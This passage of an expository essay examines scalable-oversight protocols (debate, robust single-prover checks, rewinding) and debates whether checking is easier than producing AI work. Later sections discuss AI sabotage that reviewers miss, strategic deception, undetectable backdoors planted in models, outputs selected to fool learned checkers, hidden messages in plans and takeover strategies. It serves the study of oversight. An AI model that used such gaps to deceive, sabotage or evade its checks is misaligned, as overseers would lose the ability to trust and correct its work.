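The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it gets the direction of that error right, and loses points if it gets the direction wrong. Before the human answer is available, the scoring compares each of the estimator's probabilities with the probability implied by its later estimates.

In the factoring example, the estimator can be certain that the number is not prime and still give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true, because only one of them has to be false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimator's probability was only 0.1 too low. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error is about 0.01, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

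In general, for every prover there is an estimator that uses moderately more computation than the prover and limits the prover's average gain from lying across the questions. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so each split must produce only a few subclaims.

An honest prover is guaranteed to do well only if it knows the answer to every subclaim that comes up and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that a majority of 600 studies find that a drug works, and 400 of them do. If 100 of those 400 are overturned at random, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4.

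The claim that every clause of the contract is acceptable is much less stable. If we split the clauses into ten groups and make one random group bad, each group has only a 10% chance of being bad but the conclusion is certain to be false, so ρ is 10. With d levels of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed an average score of 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1 in 100,000 for 10,000 clauses split ten ways at each of four levels. The estimator must keep a dishonest prover's gains below this, and the computation it needs grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it would take far more work than reading the contract.

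If an argument is too unstable, the prover loses even when its claim is true. The estimator protects against false claims whether or not the argument is stable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

In debate, the human judge's answer to the last question counts as correct by definition. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

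### One prover and a rule that tolerates errors

Debate requires one debater to argue for the truth and to be about as capable as its opponent. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic in some settings, so they return to a single prover. They avoid the impossibility result by considering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

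The rule that every clause must be acceptable is not robust, because changing one answer can change the result. Suppose instead that the client will accept a contract if at least 9,500 of its 10,000 clauses are acceptable, and let ε be 1%, or 100 answers. The rule is robust as long as the true number of acceptable clauses is not between 9,400 and 9,599. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The prover predicts the lawyer's answer for every clause and commits to the whole list by sending a single hash, as in Kilian's protocol.
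2. It gives a succinct argument that the list contains at least 9,500 acceptable clauses.
3. The verifier picks 200 clauses at random, and the prover reveals its predictions for them.
4. The lawyer judges those 200 clauses, and the verifier rejects if any answer differs from the prediction.

If fewer than 9,400 clauses are acceptable, any list that passes step 2 has more than 100 wrong answers. Each random check therefore has a more than 1% chance of exposing the prover, and the chance that all 200 miss is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Reducing this to 1% takes 459 checks, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 1,375. The number of checks needed is on the order of 1/ε, regardless of the contract's length.

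Because this protocol uses a hash, it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against any prover, but its verifier must do more computation and, if some questions depend on earlier answers, ask more questions.

The lawyer's answers still define what is correct, but the outcome must not depend on any small group of those answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This may work poorly for contracts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose as an example partly because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. If one clause has such a comma, 200 random checks have a 2% chance of including that clause, and asking more lawyers about each chosen clause would not improve those odds.

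Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle can be written as a low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues show that a single query is then enough, but the verifier must be able to query the polynomial at points that do not correspond to real questions. This can work when the oracle is a database, but not when it is a lawyer, who can answer only real questions.

Digital signatures offer another way around the impossibility result. Chiesa and colleagues have the judge sign every answer, so the prover can show that it has genuine answers to all the questions without the verifier asking any of them again. This works for any computation, but the judge has to answer each question once, and the verifier has to trust the judge to sign only genuine answers. The signatures also allow zero-knowledge proofs about confidential data. Chiesa and colleagues proved that without signatures, neither a single prover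 nor a debate can always keep such data secret. For example, a verifier that asks a laboratory to test a secret molecule has to reveal the molecule.

### Rewinding the prover

The protocol for contracts uses a hash because the prover could otherwise change its predictions after learning which clauses the verifier had picked. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the hash when the verifier controls the computer running the prover. After the prover has worked out its full list of predictions, the verifier saves a snapshot of it. The verifier asks about one entry, then restores the snapshot before asking about each of the others. The prover keeps no record of earlier questions, so its answers cannot depend on them and are as fixed as if it had written the list down in advance.

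The protocol still requires a robust computation and on the order of 1/ε human answers, but it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. After a one-time setup in which the verifier reads the whole program, it also needs much less computation than the protocols of Chen and colleagues. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information for itself somewhere that the verifier does not rewind.

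Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a simple image classifier as the judge. The protocol needed a median of about 76 queries to check computations that made between 256 and 67 million queries, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false claim. After setup, the verifier took an eighth of the time needed to run the largest computation directly. The contract allows at most 1% of answers to be wrong, so the same certainty would take about 2,760 random checks.

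### Reviewers who make mistakes

A real lawyer sometimes misjudges a clause, and the effect depends on the protocol. In a debate, the debaters help choose the question that the judge sees. If the lawyer is wrong about 1% of clauses, a dishonest debater may be able to steer the debate to one of them, so a low average error rate is little protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. When the verifier picks clauses at random, the prover cannot steer the choice, but the lawyer's mistakes can make an honest prover lose. With the same 1% error rate, all 200 answers match the correct predictions only about 13% of the time.

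Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse reviewers who may carry out checks incorrectly. They assume that each claim is true or false regardless of what the reviewer thinks. The reviewer accepts a claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. The analysis requires known limits on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the reviewer makes a mistake.

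Each round of Freivalds's test, for example, misses an error in a matrix product at most half the time. Suppose someone does the test by hand and makes a mistake in 2% of rounds. In the worst case, every mistake produces the wrong verdict, so a false claim passes a round with a probability of up to 52%, and a true claim fails one with a probability of 2%.

| Rounds required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
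|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 67% |

More rounds make the reviewer more likely to reject false claims, but also more likely to reject true ones. If the reviewer wants to accept at most 1% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, no number of rounds guarantees both. A single check of the contract may expose a false claim only slightly more than 1% of the time. Errors by a lawyer who misjudges 2% of clauses could therefore cancel out the evidence completely, and more checks of the same kind would not restore the guarantee.

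Smaller checks can help if people make fewer mistakes on them. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five rounds of a test like Freivalds's meet both targets, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. However, they had to assume how demanding each task is, and their simulations used language models instead of people. They also cite a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

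## Whether these results justify trust in checked AI outputs

The protocols for human judges have explicit conditions, such as a limit on how often the judge may be wrong. Many people rely on the simpler argument that humans can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves by checking the systems' work, because checking is easier than finding.

### The argument and the people who make it

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, connected this research to complexity theory in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Leike hoped to build an AI system that could do this research while people concentrated on evaluating its work. As evidence that evaluating work is easier than producing it, he first cited most computer scientists' belief that P ≠ NP. His other evidence came from everyday life. Spectators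 can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Leike conceded that this evidence does not prove that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do, but he thought it strongly suggested so.

In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), John D. Cook starts from the ease of checking a factorisation and suggests that an AI's unreliability matters less when its answers are much easier to verify than to generate. Reddy M and Karmakar, in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), call the ease of checking "morally the P-versus-NP gap" and use it as the basis of a proposal for training AI systems.

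AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for this are those where everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years, and the machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026 fit that prediction well. But the prediction is that AI will become good at passing checks, which justifies trust only if work that passes is good.

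Wei doesn't claim that checking is always easier. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but checking whether it is healthy would take years.

To get from complexity theory to trust in an AI system's work, the argument needs all of the following:

- The task has a cheap check.
- Someone can specify what counts as a correct answer.
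- The check is affordable at the sizes people actually meet.
- It catches wrong answers even when they have been selected to pass.
- The AI system supplies whatever evidence the check requires.

### What Wentworth and Christiano disagree about

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth tried to trace his differences with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, to a single belief. His best guess was that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, which would make it sensible to delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth thinks they are often hard to verify. He wrote that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers overlook such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research by AI to go wrong in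 the same way, though he still gives it some chance of success.

Several commenters rejected this account of Christiano. One pointed out that he considers hiring difficult because it is hard to verify that someone is good at a job. Another objected that "easy" and "easier than generating" are different claims. A refrigerator may have flaws that its owner cannot find, but building a better one from scratch would be harder still. Christiano's own summary, which Wentworth quotes, is that "verification is easier than generation". In 2022 Christiano wrote that this holds in virtually every field of research and development, citing practical experience, such as recognising a good paper or testing a new processor, rather than a theorem. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* notes that he largely withdrew from public debate about AI safety after joining the US government, so his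 current views may differ.

Delegation is worthwhile if checking is easier than finding, but oversight also requires checking to be fast enough to carry out in practice. If a design takes a century to produce and a decade to check, checking is ten times faster but still too slow for oversight.

Wentworth argued that a single important property that is hard to verify is enough to block delegation, if people's survival depends on it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether its concept of a human being generalises as ours does. A commenter replied that strategic deception takes many forms, some of which are detectable. Developers who found those forms could learn that their training method tends to produce deception, and then change the method or stop. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether detectable failures will come early enough and whether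 developers will act on them.

Another commenter, who broadly shares Christiano's view, argued that delegation makes sense even if verification is hard. Suppose AI systems twice as smart as people must help align systems four times as smart. If the first systems are aligned, their help improves the odds, and if they are not, people have already failed and more research by humans alone would probably not rescue them. The argument assumes that AI progress will continue whatever people do. If developers can pause, it matters a great deal whether they can tell if the first systems are aligned, which requires verification.

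### What P ≠ NP would contribute

Oversight needs a limit on the time it takes to check an answer. For problems in NP, the definition of the class already provides one, whether or not P equals NP. P ≠ NP is a claim about the minimum time needed to find an answer.

P ≠ NP is therefore not necessary for oversight. If P equalled NP and the algorithms for NP problems were practical, overseers would be better off, because they could still check a satisfying assignment and could also search for flaws themselves and quickly confirm that a formula has no solution. P ≠ NP is also not sufficient, because it does not put any particular task into NP. For example, writing a program that halts is easy, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. P ≠ NP would help explain why people want help finding answers.

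A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* defended the link more carefully, arguing that because P lies inside NP, checking an answer to a fixed yes-or-no problem never has to be harder than solving it. This is correct, but it helps little when overseers turned to an AI system because they could not solve the problem themselves.

### Tasks without a specification

In complexity theory, the prover may have far more computing power than the verifier, but both use the same definition of a correct answer. Many real tasks have no such definition. One example, from the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post, is choosing the refrigerator that best serves the buyer's long-term values. Nobody can write a program that recognises the right one, so the problem is not in NP.

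One reply was that the refrigerator question isn't a computational problem. Counting the solutions of a formula also seems to be outside NP, but anyone can describe a slow method, which is to try every assignment. Nobody can describe even a slow method for judging a refrigerator. This reply is right, and it applies to both sides, since neither P ≠ NP nor the halting problem shows whether people can judge refrigerators.

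Writing a specification is sometimes possible but too much work. A customer who receives a large program from a contractor could in principle verify it formally, but would first have to state exactly what the program should do. That may take as much work as writing the program, and the customer may not know in enough detail what they want.

Even so, people often judge work that has no formal specification. They can tell whether a chair is comfortable or a water bottle leaks without knowing how to make either. According to Leike, writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees independently judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and Leike puts agreement on accepting the top-rated papers at 94%.

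If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on about 63% of them, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. At that rate, one committee would still reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews contain some information, since the committees agree more often than chance, but their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Both could share a mistaken idea of good research.

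Wentworth answered the chair example by saying that he had often sat comfortably at a desk and only later noticed that the screen's awkward angle had made his neck sore. People can easily delegate work on the properties they can check, but those may not include all the properties that matter. Leike's own example is nutritional supplements. Buyers cannot test the contents without expensive laboratory equipment, and many supplements don't contain what the label promises.

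Preparation can make some tasks easier to check. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics problems and thorough tests for programs. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on ten alignment failures measurable with benchmarks, such as deception. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit based on long conversations. This is good evidence that people can delegate alignment research when they have a reliable measure of success.

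In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and hopes that doing a lot of it would help automate the more conceptual research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about the conceptual research because it contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them tried to sabotage the work. More opinions would not fix this if the people giving them shared the same blind spots.

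### Checks at the sizes people meet

Theorems about how running time grows can be a poor guide to running time at any particular input size, as the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 showed. A polynomial-time check can still be too slow to be practical.

An overseer with limited time also needs the total checking time to be short, not just short relative to the time needed to produce the work. If AI systems wrote 1,000 papers and each took 12 hours to review, reviewing them all would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Writing the papers by hand would take more than 80 times as long, but the backlog would still be too large for one reviewer. Machine checking has less of this problem, as the quick checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof showed.

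Defenders of oversight can reply that they don't need a theorem about growth, because they can measure how long checks take. Leike's conference figures measure this, but only for work the size of one paper. Checking can become easier or harder as the unit of work grows. A programmer in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* finds it confusing when a colleague writes a few lines in the middle of a task, but can review a finished feature much faster than build it. It is harder to judge whether it was the right feature to build, and the answer may become clear only after months of use. Other commenters added that some failures, such as zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, take decades to recognise.

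### Outputs selected to pass

Even a reviewer who rarely makes mistakes can accept mostly wrong answers if few of the answers they check are correct. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct answer and one in 1,000 wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, 99.9% of the accepted answers are correct. Now suppose an AI system generates 10,000 candidates for a hard problem, and only one is correct. The reviewer accepts that one and about ten wrong ones, so even if nobody has tried to deceive the reviewer, an accepted answer has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

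Reddy M and Karmakar analyse a simple model of this effect. Each candidate has a true quality G and a checker's score P, which both follow a standard bell curve and have correlation ρ. The system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. G equals ρP plus independent noise. Selecting by P doesn't affect the noise, which still averages zero, so the winner's expected quality is ρ times the expected highest score, or roughly ρ√(2 ln N) for large N. With ρ = 0.5, the winner's expected quality is half what it would be with a perfect checker. Matching a perfect checker that sees N candidates would take about N^(1/ρ²) = N⁴ candidates, although the two researchers note that this formula overstates the number needed when N is small.

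In this model a poor checker slows progress but never reverses it. The accompanying experiments show that it can do more harm than that. In one, the task was to reconstruct a hidden program made of four simple operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. A candidate program's true quality was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. One checker ran the programs. The other was a statistical model, trained on 1,000 labelled examples, that used only a program's length and its operations, alone and in adjacent pairs.

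| Candidates | Quality of the learned checker's choice, relative to running the programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 16 | 64% |
| 128 | 40% |
| 512 | 31% |
| 2,048 | 13% |

With 2,048 candidates, the programs chosen by running them were right on 83% of test inputs on average, while those chosen by the learned checker were right on 10%. The accuracy of the checker's choices peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell, even though their scores kept rising. In a larger experiment with about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling.

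The two researchers also tested language models as judges of computer code. A weak judge's choices fell further behind as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger judge held up better. A language model instructed to fool the judge failed to raise the judge's scores, but selecting from honest attempts was enough to find bad programs that the judge rated highly. In a separate training experiment, a fixed learned checker gave rising scores while true performance fell by 90%. Updating the checker with a small stream of real test results left performance six times higher than with the fixed one. The experiments are small, but they support the view that a learned checker needs regular comparison with the truth.

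A sound verifier doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee covers every false claim, however convincing. If each false claim passes with probability at most 1 in 10³⁵, the chance that any of a billion passes is at most 1 in 10²⁶.

Commenters on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disagreed about how much soundness oversight needs. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems. If missing one carried the death penalty, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching bad work.

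Which side is right depends on how much harm a single missed attempt can do. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of catching each sabotage attempt. The chance of catching at least one of 50 is 99.5%, so the reviewer will soon expose a system that cheats routinely. But the first attempt succeeds 90% of the time. That may be acceptable if people can repair the damage, but not if one success is catastrophic.

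Wentworth also warned that a lack of known examples of undetectable flaws is weak evidence, since people would not notice them. The reply was to study cases where the truth eventually becomes known. In software, for example, a successful attack shows that a vulnerability is real, so researchers can measure whether reviewers need one hour or a hundred to understand it. In mathematics, an unintentional error in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem went undetected for eleven years until Percy Heawood found it.

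Leike accepts that outputs designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. He notes that if reviewers cannot safely run code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to plant flaws in AI models that no efficient test can detect. But it is sometimes possible to remove flaws from a model without detecting them.

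### Answers that come without evidence

An NP verifier is useful only if someone supplies a certificate. An AI system may produce a correct answer without one, like the small transformer that learned to compute greatest common divisors from answers alone.

An overseer's natural response is to demand evidence and reject work that lacks it, as commenters proposed for Wentworth's halting example. The overseer will then also reject some good work, just as a computer that runs only programs with safety proofs will exclude some safe ones. When the rejected work is valuable, people will be tempted to make exceptions.

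Proofs are also easier to demand in some fields than in others. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post suggested requiring AI systems to prove that their alignment work is valid, and expected this to favour theoretical research over experiments. Even a valid proof rests on assumptions. If an AI system gave someone a formal proof that a particular refrigerator best serves their long-term values, they could check every step and still not know whether the proof described their values correctly.

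Other claims are hard to check because they are about something being absent. A commenter compared the claim that a plan contains no hidden message to a coNP problem, since the claim is not easy to confirm even after seeing the plan. Checking that a series of actions is not the first half of a strategy for taking over the world might be more like a PSPACE problem, because it depends on every way the second half could unfold. An interactive proof could help only if someone first wrote the claim as a formula, and nobody knows how to do that for a claim about a takeover.
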